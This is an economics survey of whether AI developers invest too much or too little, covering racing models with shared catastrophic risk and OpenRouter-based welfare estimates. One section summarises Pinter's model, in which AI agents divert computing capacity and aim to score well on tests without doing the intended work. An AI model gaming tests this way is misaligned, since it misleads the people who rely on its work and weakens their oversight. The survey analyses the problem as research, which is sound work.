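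Developers can invest more than a planner would want even if they capture little of the value they create. A developer that earns $3 on each automated task gains proportionally as much from expanding as one that earns $20. Its revenue includes sales that reduce its customers' joint profit, so it can overinvest without taking anything from rival developers. Whether it does still depends on how much value users keep.

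The calculation assumes that firms buy just as much AI when their own sales fall, which isn't the case in Fornaro and Wolf's model. With a fixed real interest rate, firms in the model use capital for more tasks but produce less, and the two effects leave total investment unchanged. With full employment, the long-run capital stock grows by at least 18 percent. The conditions that make the demand externality serious therefore also limit the rise in AI investment. When other spending replaces the lost demand, investment rises more, but there is less reason to call the extra automation excessive.

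Farboodi and colleagues find a different problem: the market puts automation capital into the wrong tasks because firms ignore the future value of the data they produce. Their main model has no unemployment or shortage of demand, and the total amount of capital is fixed, so the planner can only change where it goes. The planner moves capital toward tasks with little data until the elasticity of substitution between tasks exceeds one divided by the returns to data, and away from them above that point. If those returns are 0.5, the switch comes at an elasticity of 2. A uniform tax on automated tasks would not correct the problem, because it would discourage automation even in tasks where the planner wants more capital.

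## The view that shared catastrophic risk calls for slower investment than firms choose

An economy can recover from lost sales and unemployment, but many AI researchers and developers also fear a catastrophe, such as a loss of control over advanced AI, that could kill most people or everyone. It would harm the developer that caused it, its rivals and the rest of the world. A planner who accounts for this risk may want less AI, or want it later, even if there is only one developer.

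### A planner with no rivals

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, reduces the choice to one condition. Using advanced AI for T years multiplies consumption per person by e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). The planner keeps using AI as long as

δ · v(c) ≤ g, where v(c) = u(c) / [u′(c) · c]

The term v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth around $250,000 and yearly consumption per person is about $40,000, so v is about 6. Another year of AI brings extra growth of g but carries a probability δ of losing lives worth v. The planner stops when v(c) = g/δ.

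Suppose AI makes consumption grow 10 percent a year. If the risk is 2 percent a year, g/δ is 5, which is below v's starting value of 6, so the planner never starts. If the risk is 1 percent, g/δ is 10, and the planner continues until people are rich enough for v to reach 10. How long that takes depends on γ (η in GATE), which sets how quickly extra consumption loses value. The table applies Jones's formula to three of his values of γ and to GATE's default.

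| γ | Years of AI use | Final consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 1.45 (GATE's default) | 8.8 | 2.4 times | 8% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

Jones made up the 1 and 2 percent risks for illustration. The more robust result is that the planner becomes more cautious as people get richer, because a life is then worth more and extra consumption less.

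Profit doesn't lose value in this way, so v equals 1 for a firm that maximizes expected profit. If its profit also grows at rate g, the firm continues whenever δ is below g. With growth of 10 percent and a yearly risk of 2 percent, the firm therefore always continues, while the planner never starts. This gap exists even for a monopolist, although owners who value their own lives would be more careful than the formula implies.

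In this model, the risk depends on how much AI people use, and using it more slowly doesn't make it safer. The case for slower investment requires the further assumption that waiting reduces the danger or lets people learn how large it is.

### Waiting to learn whether AI is harmful

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a planner who learns by waiting. Each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to be harmful, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. If both technologies suit a sector equally well, the planner adopts the new one there when

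Q_N − Q_O > μλη · [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (d − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the extra output from switching now, where Q_N and Q_O are output with the new and old technologies. The right side is the expected loss from being stuck with a harmful technology. It depends on the probability μ that the technology is harmful, the yearly rate λ at which a real danger would become apparent, and the probability η that the sector can't switch back. The harm is d times the sector's output, ρ is the discount rate, and g_N and g_O are the growth rates of the two technologies.

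Each year without a disaster lowers μ. In the main example it starts at 20 percent and falls to about 3 percent after 40 years. The planner starts with the sectors where harm would be smallest and takes about 40 years to reach full adoption if the new technology grows 2.6 percent a year. If it grows 3.8 percent a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Harm grows with the technology's power, so at a discount rate of 4 percent, permanent harm costs as much as 71 years of harm at today's level in the slower case and 500 years in the faster one. (If the harm is smaller than the sector's output, faster growth speeds up adoption instead.)

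Firms use the same rule but count only the harm they bear themselves. Suppose a sector's harm would be four times its output and the firm would bear half of that harm. With growth of 2.6 percent, the planner would adopt after about 40 years and the firm after about 29. Because firms adopt earlier, developers sell more AI early on, which raises their return on investing in it.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the technology's harms as time passes, no matter how few sectors use it. If people discover harms mainly through use, they learn less by waiting, and a planner might want early trials in a few sectors.

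### Gan's racing wedge

Gan adds competition among several labs during a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab spends 5 percent of its computing power on safety research, chooses how much to spend on capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab has at stake.

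Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a slower lab knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer exposed to the dangers of that level. Gan calls the net effect the value of a month, V, which is the amount by which another month of delay lowers cumulative hazard, H. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

Suppose one of N labs considers arriving a month later. Its work creates one Nth of the hazard, so its delay removes only V/N. The delay costs it r, the monthly discount rate, and also worsens its odds of winning commercial leadership. If π is that prize's share of everything the labs have at stake, and κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds, the worse odds cost it κπ(N − 1)/N. The lab accepts the delay only if

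V ≥ Nr + κπ(N − 1)

A common rule that delays every lab by a month removes the whole of V and leaves everyone's odds unchanged, so the labs as a group accept the delay if V ≥ r. The difference between these two hurdles is the racing wedge:

racing wedge = (N − 1)r + κπ(N − 1)

The first term is the hazard externality, and the second is the contest, in which each lab tries to take the prize from the others. Gan's baseline has three labs, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. The hazard externality adds 0.5 percentage points to the hurdle and the contest adds 7.5, bringing it to 8.25 percent a month. The table shows what happens when Gan removes one or both terms.

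| Case | Hurdle per month | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The takeoff ends within six years even at 0.06 percent of compute, because each lab's computing power doubles every six months. If the common rule can delay arrival by at most a year, the takeoff takes 30 months and the probability of catastrophe is 47 percent.

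The contest's share of the gap depends on which force Gan removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the drop that a common rule achieves. Removing the hazard externality first lowers it to 33 percent, so the contest accounts for only the remaining 39 percent of the drop. The two forces multiply each other because a lab that counts a third of the hazard it creates behaves as if every private gain from speed, including its gain from the contest, were three times as large.

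The split also depends on how dangerous a full-speed takeoff is.

| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between racing and common rule | 69 points | 21 points |
| Contest's share, removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share, removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

When AI is less dangerous, each month of delay prevents less hazard, so a weaker contest between firms is enough to explain the same racing speed. In that case, the hazard externality accounts on average for more than half of the gap between the market and the planner.

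### What the 18 and 69 months depend on

Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent risk as inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half of their compute on capability research, and sets the strength of the contest so that this is their best choice. The contest's large role therefore follows partly from the assumed speed of the race, and is not a measurement of how labs behave.

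The model calculates the 69 months, but the figure depends on how much safety researchers learn by waiting. Gan sets this rate so that a year's pause at the start would lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent, using the AI Futures Project's judgment about a strict safety regime. At that rate, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage by 64 percent. If researchers learned nothing by waiting, delay would only lengthen the exposure to danger, and labs would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

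Gan's explanation of the race fails if the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, because discounting and the hazard externality alone would then push labs past the assumed 50 percent. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites report median risks of only 5 to 10 percent, but Gan argues that the model needs a higher number because it assumes a full-speed takeoff. At a risk of 10 percent, a month's delay from the racing pace would still lower cumulative hazard by 0.63 percent, more than the common rule's hurdle of 0.25 percent. The case for some slowing holds at lower risks, but the case for waiting 69 months is much weaker.

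Requiring labs to spend more on safety without limiting their speed reduces risk less than a common rule does. If every lab spends 25 percent of its compute on safety, racing labs raise their capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the risk falls only to 54 percent. With the same safety spending under a common rule, the risk falls to 4 percent. Gan applies this result to the accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026, which provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed.

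### Why sharing every finding slows the race

In Gan's model, labs that publish every capability finding immediately slow to the pace the common rule would set, even without the rule. All labs then work from one shared frontier, so no lab can get a head start and the contest disappears. Publication also removes the hazard externality. With three labs, one lab's extra research brings everyone's arrival forward and raises the shared hazard, each by a third as much as if all three did the same. The lab therefore weighs earlier arrival against added hazard in the same proportion as the group does, and it stops at V = r.

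The usual worry about knowledge spillovers is that they weaken firms' incentive to do research. In Jones and Williams's model, firms do too little research because others benefit from it. Here the weaker incentive is useful because the research is dangerous.

The result holds only if labs publish all their research immediately. A lab that delays publication keeps a head start until it publishes, and keeping research private restores the incentive to race. Gan does not account for published findings also reaching foreign developers. In the model, computing power grows regardless of what labs expect to earn, but real investors might stop paying for data centers if every discovery were free to rivals.

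### More firms and the same resources

In Gan's model, where each new lab brings its own computing power, adding a third lab shortens the takeoff from 28 months to 18, and adding a fourth shortens it to 15. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models firms that divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety. It finds that when there are more firms, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so AI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does, even though total investment hasn't risen.

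Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms expect to gain from achieving artificial general intelligence only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, they keep racing even though they expect a net loss from achieving it. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

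The effect of extra resources on safety changes at the same number of firms. Giving each firm more computing power or money always brings AI sooner. It can also make AI safer when there are few firms, because they spend part of it on safety, but it makes a catastrophe more likely when there are many. Limits on computing power could therefore make AI less safe in a concentrated industry. One alternative that UChicago Harris describes is to have fewer competitors and give each more support.

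### Whether a larger catastrophe deters developers

It seems natural that developers would hold back if the catastrophe were bad enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that its size makes no difference once a race is under way. Two developers each decide whether to deploy first. Deployment costs I, the AI is worth V if it is safe, and it is safe with probability p. A catastrophe costs each developer D. If the second developer gets nothing,

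payoff from going first = pV − (1 − p)D − I

payoff from going second = −(1 − p)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels, and a developer goes first as soon as V exceeds I/p. A planner who counts both developers' losses waits until V reaches [I + 2(1 − p)D]/p.

Suppose deployment costs $100 billion, the AI is 90 percent likely to be safe, and a catastrophe would cost each of two developers $10 trillion. A developer deploys once safe AI is worth $111 billion. If it counted its own expected loss from a catastrophe, it would need $1.2 trillion to break even. A planner who counts both developers' losses would need $2.3 trillion. If the catastrophe were ten times as costly, the planner's threshold would rise almost tenfold, but the developer would still deploy at $111 billion. A planner who also counted everyone else's losses would wait even longer.

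The cancellation depends on the other developer deploying immediately, and at the same risk, if one holds back. If there is instead a 10 percent chance that the rival would also hold back, going first adds $100 billion in expected catastrophe costs compared with waiting, and the developer's threshold doubles to $222 billion. A larger catastrophe would raise the threshold further.

Tan suggests two ways to change the payoffs. A developer could post a bond that it loses if it deploys without independent safety certification, but the bond would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe, or $20 trillion in the example, to match the planner's threshold. Sharing the prize would also weaken the reason to go first. In the example, the second developer would have to receive 48 percent of it.

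Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion by letting developers watch and respond to each other. In their model, two firms choose their speed at every moment, while safety research advances at a fixed rate slower than the firms' top speed. The risk of catastrophe begins when the leading firm gets ahead of safety research. If that risk is low, both firms race. If it is intermediate, they may either race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects the other to do. If it is high, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm with a lead would rather pause even while its rival races to catch up.

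Suppose full-speed development by both firms would raise each one's profit by 10 percent a year, and safety advances at half that speed. Developing at full speed instead of keeping pace with safety then adds 5 percentage points to profit growth. If the hazard from full-speed development is equivalent to more than 5 percent a year, both firms earn more by keeping to the safe pace. The firms count only their own profits, so a planner who also counted everyone else's losses might want them to slow down at a lower hazard.

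Restraint therefore depends heavily on what firms can see of each other. When they can hide new capabilities until deployment, a firm can build a lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain. In another model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that stops can't start again. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop at a limited level of technology, though it may be higher than a monopolist would choose. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, or each thinks its rival may never stop, they can continue until disaster is certain.

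### Misalignment risk without a race

Shared risk can cause overinvestment even where nobody gains by being first. An example is Pinter's model, in which AI agents divert computing capacity from useful work. An agent might aim to score well on a test without doing the intended work.

In the version with one sector, investors ignore three effects of their combined investment:

- More AI capacity raises the demand for workers and therefore wages. Higher wages make the agents' useful work less profitable, so they divert more capacity.
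- More diversion makes a loss that hits all firms more likely.
- A likelier loss lowers the expected reward for useful work but not the agents' reward for diversion, so they divert still more.

Under Pinter's conditions, all three point the same way, and a small coordinated cut in AI capacity raises welfare. Spending more on checking what the agents do, with capacity unchanged, doesn't necessarily raise welfare, because better-controlled agents also push up wages. Moving some money from capacity to checking does. A planner may therefore want a different mix of AI investment as well as a smaller amount.

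The size of this effect is unknown. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values, and their central answers imply that little is diverted and that the common risk adds little to that diversion. These answers are the models' judgments, and some of their pessimistic scenarios imply much larger losses. The effect can also reverse with more than one sector, as in the earlier two-sector example.

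### What delay costs

Critics of slowing down reply that delay also means more deaths and less growth. Jones weighs these benefits of AI against its danger in a second version of the model, where adopting AI carries a single extinction risk at the start. With γ at 2, the planner accepts a risk of up to 4.9 percent for growth of 10 percent a year, and only 7.1 percent even for infinite consumption. If AI also halves the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the acceptable risk for 10 percent growth rises to 29 percent. Longer lives and a lower chance of extinction are both measured in years of life, so the benefit of longer lives doesn't shrink as people get richer.

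That 29 percent compares having AI now with never having it. Delay is a different choice because it only postpones the benefits, and people go on living in the meantime. Under the same assumptions, the planner would wait a year to reduce the extinction risk from 20 percent to 19.7 percent.

Counting lives directly leads to a similar conclusion. If AI would halve the death rate, each month of delay would lead to the deaths of about one person in 2,400, or 0.04 percent of the population. In Gan's baseline, slowing from the racing pace by a month raises the chance that everyone survives by about two percentage points. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, the increase is 1.3 points. In either case, delay would save at least 30 times as many lives as it would lose, in expectation.

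Counting the growth lost to delay does little to weaken the case for slower investment. If AI will bring the same benefits whenever it arrives, a month's delay reduces their present value by at most a month of discounting, however large they are. GATE's discount rate, after allowing for population growth, is about 0.4 percent a month. Using that rate as the hurdle in Gan's model would give a takeoff of between 55 and 69 months, so a planner who counts users' gains could still choose a takeoff much longer than the 18 months of the race.

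The reply is much stronger if waiting does little to make AI safer. In Gan's model, labs learn about safety every month, and half of that learning needs no dedicated computing power. But if researchers can learn little about safety until they have more advanced systems to study, an early delay would sacrifice lives and growth for only a slight reduction in risk.

Another objection is that a developer that slows down alone may hand the lead to its rivals. In Gan's baseline, one lab that adopts the common rule's pace alone achieves only 27 percent of the risk reduction that the rule would bring if it bound all three labs. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, however, expect rivals to slow down too if a firm can commit convincingly to a safer pace.

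If the most careful developer slows down alone, the risk could even rise. In Tan's model, suppose a developer thinks its own AI is 90 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 88 percent. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the developer believes that deploying first lowers its expected loss by $200 billion. That is twice the cost of deployment, so it would deploy first even if it expected no revenue. The more it fears a catastrophe, the more reason it has to hurry, and its rival may also believe its own AI is the safer one.

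## Whether AI developers take more from rivals than they leave to users

Apart from catastrophic risk, the disagreement about AI investment begins with how much profit a developer takes from its rivals and how much value it leaves to users. Most evidence on these amounts comes from companies in general. Zhang and colleagues estimated how the two compare for AI models in a December 2026 version of their paper, using weekly sales on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026. OpenRouter is a marketplace where companies that build AI applications buy access to models from nearly every major developer. Buyers can switch models by changing one line of code.

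### How fast a model loses its share

A trained model answers a question as well two years after release as it did on the first day, so any loss of revenue share comes from competition. Zhang and colleagues followed 62 frontier versions, each among the most capable tenth of models on sale at its release. Counting from the fourth week, to give buyers time to adopt it, the median version lost half of its revenue share within about twelve weeks and 96 percent within a year. OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 18 percent of paid revenue on the marketplace but had less than 1 percent a year after its launch. The decline is fastest in programming, which makes up half of the traffic, but in translation, versions lost no share in their first year.

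To work out who gained the lost share, the researchers used a comparison group of versions at least 26 weeks old with unchanged prices, assuming that buyers' opinions of these no longer changed. If the group's combined share falls 5 percent in a week, the alternatives must have become more attractive by that much, and each newer version's sales show how much it contributed. Newer versions from rival developers took an estimated four fifths of the lost share. The developer's own newer versions took between a tenth and a third, depending on how closely one developer's versions substitute for one another. Price changes accounted for almost none of the loss. The rivals' portion falls to 53 percent if the comparison group includes only versions at least a year old, though few such versions existed early in the period.

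Developers seldom change the price of a version already on sale, and they raise it about as often as they cut it. Competition lowers prices through new versions that offer more capability per dollar. The price of a given level of capability falls about 70 percent a year, so a job that costs $100 today would cost about $30 in a year and $9 in two.

Shares always add up to 100 percent, so whatever one version loses, others must gain. The four-fifths figure therefore does not by itself show that developers mostly take business from one another and invest too much. Paid revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year. Among versions still on sale after a year, the median version's dollar revenue was only 8 percent lower than after its launch. If the market had grown only as fast as the largest developers' total revenue, the fall would have been 67 to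 78 percent. The four-fifths figure also leaves out what buyers gain from better models.

### Comparing rivals' losses with users' gains

Zhang and colleagues' welfare test includes both what developers take from rivals and what they leave to users. In early 2026, three developers each had more than 5 percent of paid revenue. The model treats them as equals, each with 27 percent of the market. The other 19 percent goes to an outside option, represented by an open-weight AI model, which anyone can download and run. This option sells at cost, so nobody loses profit when buyers leave it.

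When one developer improves its model, it draws new buyers from its two rivals and the outside option in proportion to their market shares. The rivals together have 54 percent of the market and the outside option has 19 percent, for a total of 73 percent. Out of every 100 new buyers, then, 74 come from rivals and 26 from the outside option. Business stealing is the profit that rivals lose on those 74.

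Uncaptured surplus is what the improvement is worth to the developer's existing buyers, who get a better model at the same price. New buyers gain very little from a small improvement, since they were nearly indifferent between the two models. If the improvement is worth $1 to each existing buyer, it attracts as many new buyers as a $1 price cut would. If the developer's price already maximizes its profit, such a small cut would leave profit unchanged, because the profit from the new buyers would offset the $1 lost on each existing one. The improvement's value to existing buyers therefore equals the profit on all 100 new buyers.

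If all developers earn the same profit per buyer, this gives

business stealing / uncaptured surplus = (1 − s₀ − s)/(1 − s) = 0.54/0.73 = 0.74

where s₀ is the outside option's share and s is the developer's own share. This is the result under static pricing, in which each developer sets its most profitable price given its rivals' prices. The speed at which versions lose share doesn't affect the ratio. If buyers respond more strongly to capability, business stealing and uncaptured surplus both grow in the same proportion.

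The difference in incentives also depends on the developer's own gain. Let θ measure how strongly buyers respond to capability. Zhang and colleagues estimate it at 2.74, which means that one standard deviation more capability multiplies a version's share by about fifteen, relative to the outside option. For a small improvement, measured in multiples of the developer's current profit,

developer's gain = 1 + θ(1 − s) = 3.00

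taken from rivals = θ(1 − s₀ − s) = 1.48

left to users = θ(1 − s) = 2.00

society's gain = 3.00 − 1.48 + 2.00 = 3.52

The first line includes a 1 because buyers use a more capable model more. A planner values a better model 17 percent more than its developer does, because society's gain is that much larger than the developer's. In the terms of the first section's example, a is 0.43 and b is 0.42. Their sum is 0.85, so a developer in that example would invest 73 percent as much as the planner.

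### Prices, margins and the range of the ratio

Developers may not price this way, so Zhang and colleagues also calculate the ratio without assuming static pricing. It is then

λ × margin × (1 − s₀ − s)

where λ is how strongly buyers respond to price and the margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving the model. Comparing versions of similar capability gives a λ of 0.69, and following buyers after a developer changes a price gives 0.87. Working backward from developers' margins gives 1.39 to 1.87, and the highest estimate from any method is 2.05. With margins from 40 to 80 percent, the ratio ranges from 0.15 to 0.89. Even at a margin of 80 percent, λ would have to exceed 2.3 for business stealing to be larger than uncaptured surplus.

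The low end of the range is hard to believe. If λ were 0.69, a 10 percent price increase would reduce a developer's sales by less than 7 percent, so the developer could raise its revenue while selling less. The estimate is probably too low because expensive versions have advantages, such as reliability, that benchmarks miss. Buyers who pay more for these advantages then appear less sensitive to price than they are. The higher values of λ, which give ratios closer to 0.74, are more plausible.

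*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, gives a much lower figure that has the same problem. (A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of one.) Across models, a 10 percent lower price goes with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. This comparison doesn't hold quality constant, so it can't show how use would change if a developer raised the price of one model. The study also finds that closed models, whose weights developers keep private, do the high-value tasks, while open models do a large volume of lower-value ones. A better closed model may therefore take more of its new buyers from other closed models than the 74 in 100 above. If all its new buyers came from paid rivals, the ratio would be one.

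Margins also differ a lot between developers. When other companies host an open-weight model, the cheapest host's price roughly indicates the cost of serving it. Zhang and colleagues compared these prices with what the models' own developers charge and found a median margin of 73 percent. Alibaba's was 83 percent and DeepSeek's was 10 percent. They could not observe the margins of closed developers, which earn much of the revenue.

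These differences could reverse the result for some developers. Under static pricing, if rivals earned more than 1.35 times as much per buyer as the developer with the better model, they would lose more profit than that developer's users gained. A low-margin challenger that draws customers from a high-margin leader could then invest too much, even if developers on average invest too little.

### What the welfare test leaves out

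OpenRouter's buyers switch unusually easily. Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025) documents that many of them use several models at once. The data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts and developers' own consumer products, such as the ChatGPT app. The outside option in those markets could be larger or smaller than 19 percent, which would change the ratio.

The measured outside option also differs from the one in the model. It consists of free services, small AI models and models that the researchers couldn't match to benchmark results. Many well-known open-weight models count as paid rivals instead. If their developers earn little profit per buyer, they lose less when a competitor takes their buyers than the formula assumes, and the true ratio is below 0.74.

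The formula may also overstate what users gain. It assumes that different models suit different buyers, so a second model as good as the leader still benefits the buyers it suits better. If buyers choose between equally good models mostly by habit or chance, a developer that catches up with its rivals adds less than the formula implies. The planner also can't merge research programs or share their results, so the test doesn't measure the waste when several developers pay for the same research.

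The ratio assumes that rivals' strategies stay fixed. Zhang and colleagues relax this assumption in a game with two developers. The research frontier advances every month, and each developer decides whether to pay for a release that brings its model up to the frontier or keep selling its old one. The table shows how many releases each developer makes per year. The planner's numbers use a λ of 1.87, which gives users' gains less weight than the lower estimates of λ would.

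| Cost of a release, as a share of yearly market revenue | Developers acting together | Developers competing | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.6% | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 4% | 1.3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 6% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

Competing developers release more often than a cartel would but less often than the planner would. At costs between 1 and 3 percent, the developers did not settle into a stable pattern, because each kept changing its best response to the other. In the game, the frontier advances at the same speed whatever the developers do, so the results can show that they release models too seldom but not that they do too little research.

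The test leaves out harm to outsiders. In the calculation above, society gains 3.52 and the developer gains 3.00, so harm worth more than about 15 percent of society's gain would make the developer's incentive too strong. The catastrophic risks in Gan's model could easily be that large.

It also leaves out knowledge spillovers, which would strengthen the case for more investment. The OpenRouter figures imply that developers as a group keep 43 percent of an improvement's value, whereas Nordhaus estimated that innovators in general keep about 2 percent. One reason for the difference is that Zhang and colleagues assume an improvement loses value for society as fast as it does for the developer when newer models overtake it. Nordhaus kept counting the savings from an idea after rivals had copied it. If later models build on earlier ones, society keeps part of an improvement's value long after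 the version that introduced it has lost its buyers.

### Why the BIS result has the opposite sign

*The AI investment race*, the BIS paper, finds that AI firms invest 1.5 to 3 times the efficient amount. Most of the apparent conflict with the OpenRouter result could come from whether the efficient amount counts users' gains. When one developer makes an improvement, it gains 3.00, its rivals lose 1.48, and users gain 2.00. Developers as a group therefore gain 1.52, about half of what the one developer gains. In the square-root example, gains of this size would lead developers to invest 3.9 times as much as a cartel but only 73 percent as much as the planner. The two results are therefore compatible if the efficient amount in the BIS paper leaves out users, as the measure in BIS's annual report does.

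The two models also differ in how much the market can expand. In the model where developers compete for a few dominant positions, a developer gains mostly at its rivals' expense. In the OpenRouter model, a developer with a better AI model also attracts buyers who would otherwise choose the outside option. The table shows how the results change with the outside option's share when there are three equal developers and θ is 2.74.

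| Outside option's share | Business stealing / uncaptured surplus | Planner's gain / developer's gain | Developer's gain / joint gain of all developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.8 |
| 15% (after May 2025) | 0.79 | 1.14 | 2.1 |
| 19% (early 2026) | 0.74 | 1.17 | 2.0 |
| 27% (up to May 2025) | 0.64 | 1.24 | 1.8 |
| 39% (if open-weight models catch up further) | 0.51 | 1.34 | 1.5 |

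In a market with no outside option, developers' incentive to invest would be almost three times what is best for them as a group, but exactly equal to the planner's. In this model, a lack of room for the market to expand therefore can't cause overinvestment when the benchmark counts users as well as developers.

Zhang and colleagues assume that growth in the number of buyers doesn't depend on better models. If better models cause some of that growth, more of a developer's new buyers come from outside the market, and the ratio is below 0.74. Traffic on OpenRouter grew from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, partly because the marketplace became better known. Existing buyers also use more tokens. Coding agents used 41,000 tokens per request in March 2026 and 118,000 in October, as the price of a given level of capability fell.

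The results also concern different things, since the welfare test measures the value of a better model, while BIS studies the money firms commit to data centers and chips. A frontier training run costs roughly $100 million to $1 billion, while the five largest cloud companies plan to spend more than $1 trillion on AI from 2025 through 2026. Developers could spend too much in total and still improve their models too slowly if they repeat one another's research, as ten firms do in Dasgupta and Stiglitz's example. The same could happen if firms rush to secure chips before their rivals. Both results could then hold even if the BIS benchmark does include the benefits to users.

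### Imitation and distillation

How much value a developer leaves to others also depends on how quickly they can copy its models. Between early 2024 and May 2026, the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model fell from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations of capability. The frontier advances by about 1.03 standard deviations a year, so the open-weight lag shrank from about nine months to four and a half.

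Zhang and colleagues use their higher figure for price sensitivity to estimate that another narrowing of almost the same size would be worth 18 percent of yearly paid revenue to buyers. It would also put more pressure on paid developers. If they all stopped improving their models, they would lose share to open-weight models at a rate of about 66 percent a year instead of 41 percent.

Some of this gain to buyers is a spillover from frontier research, but only to the extent that open-weight developers catch up by copying. One way to copy is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a stronger model's answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries the findings of a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company documents and government records on distillation. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong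 University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and built 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. Developers who distill a model pay for each answer once and can reuse it in training as often as they like, and the price doesn't reflect what the answer is worth to a competitor.

Distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. A U.S. official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also played a part. The size of the wedge depends partly on who is right. If the official is, U.S. developers create a large spillover to rivals and those rivals' customers, but if the others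 are, much of the catching up would have happened anyway.

Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent U.S. developers now borrow from Chinese ones too, by building products on their open models. Chinese developers therefore also create spillovers, and the world may do too little research even where one country gains from copying another.

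Imitation weakens the incentive to make an advance, but a developer that can copy cheaply and then win customers from high-margin leaders may have too strong an incentive to copy. Funding more frontier research and funding more copies of existing models could therefore have opposite effects on welfare.

*Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026) points out that developers may stop releasing open weights, especially if they get closer to the frontier, where they would gain more by selling access themselves. Users' outside option would then shrink, and more of each developer's gain would come from business stealing. Less copying would also mean fewer spillovers, so market investment would be closer to what the planner would choose, but users would pay more.

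### What users gain compared with what they pay

The OpenRouter study infers users' gains from buyers' choices rather than observing them directly. For consumer products, the best available figures show how little the average user pays. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users and 50 million paying subscribers in February 2026. OpenAI's annualized revenue was $25 billion, about 66 percent of it from ChatGPT. ChatGPT's revenue therefore comes to about $18 a year per weekly user, and more than nine in ten users pay nothing.

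These figures don't measure how much value users get. If, for illustration, the average user would accept $5 a month to give up ChatGPT, its yearly value would be $54 billion, more than three times its revenue. At $1.50 a month, its value would be slightly less than its revenue. Even a good estimate of the total would not settle the question, because users who lost ChatGPT could keep much of that value by switching to a rival. For investment, the relevant amount is how much value the next improvement adds.

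Free users receive much of that improvement without paying for it. In 2025, OpenAI spent $8.0 billion on computing power to run its models, including about $3.5 billion for users who don't pay. Some of that spending is an investment in future customers, and some of those customers would otherwise have subscribed to a rival. The free service can therefore give users value that OpenAI doesn't capture while also taking business from rivals.

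OpenAI's share of the value could also rise. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* calculates that 200 million consumer subscriptions and 100 million business seats would bring in $52.8 billion a year, or almost $5 a month for each of ChatGPT's current 900 million weekly users. If users valued the service at only $5 a month, OpenAI would collect nearly all of that value, and further improvements would leave users a large surplus only if they attracted new users or made the service more valuable.

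### Measurements that would settle the matter

The most useful experiment would be to offer randomly chosen buyers different prices for the same model. Zhang and colleagues had no such experiment, so their estimates of λ cover a wide range. If margins are around 73 percent and the market shares are as above, business stealing exceeds uncaptured surplus only when λ is above about 2.5. The experiment would also show how many buyers attracted by a lower price would otherwise have used a rival, an open-weight model or no AI. It would need to run for several months, because buyers take more than five weeks to complete half of their eventual response to a change.

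Closed developers could disclose their margins on each product, which would show whether customers tend to move to developers that earn more or less per buyer. If they tend to move to developers that earn less, 0.74 understates the profit that rivals lose.

Researchers could measure what users gain from a new model by offering randomly chosen people money to use last year's model for a month instead. The smallest payment each person accepts would show how much they value the improvement. The study should include both free and business users, who may value it very differently. Researchers could then compare the total value to users with the extra revenue the new model brings its developer and the revenue it takes from rivals.

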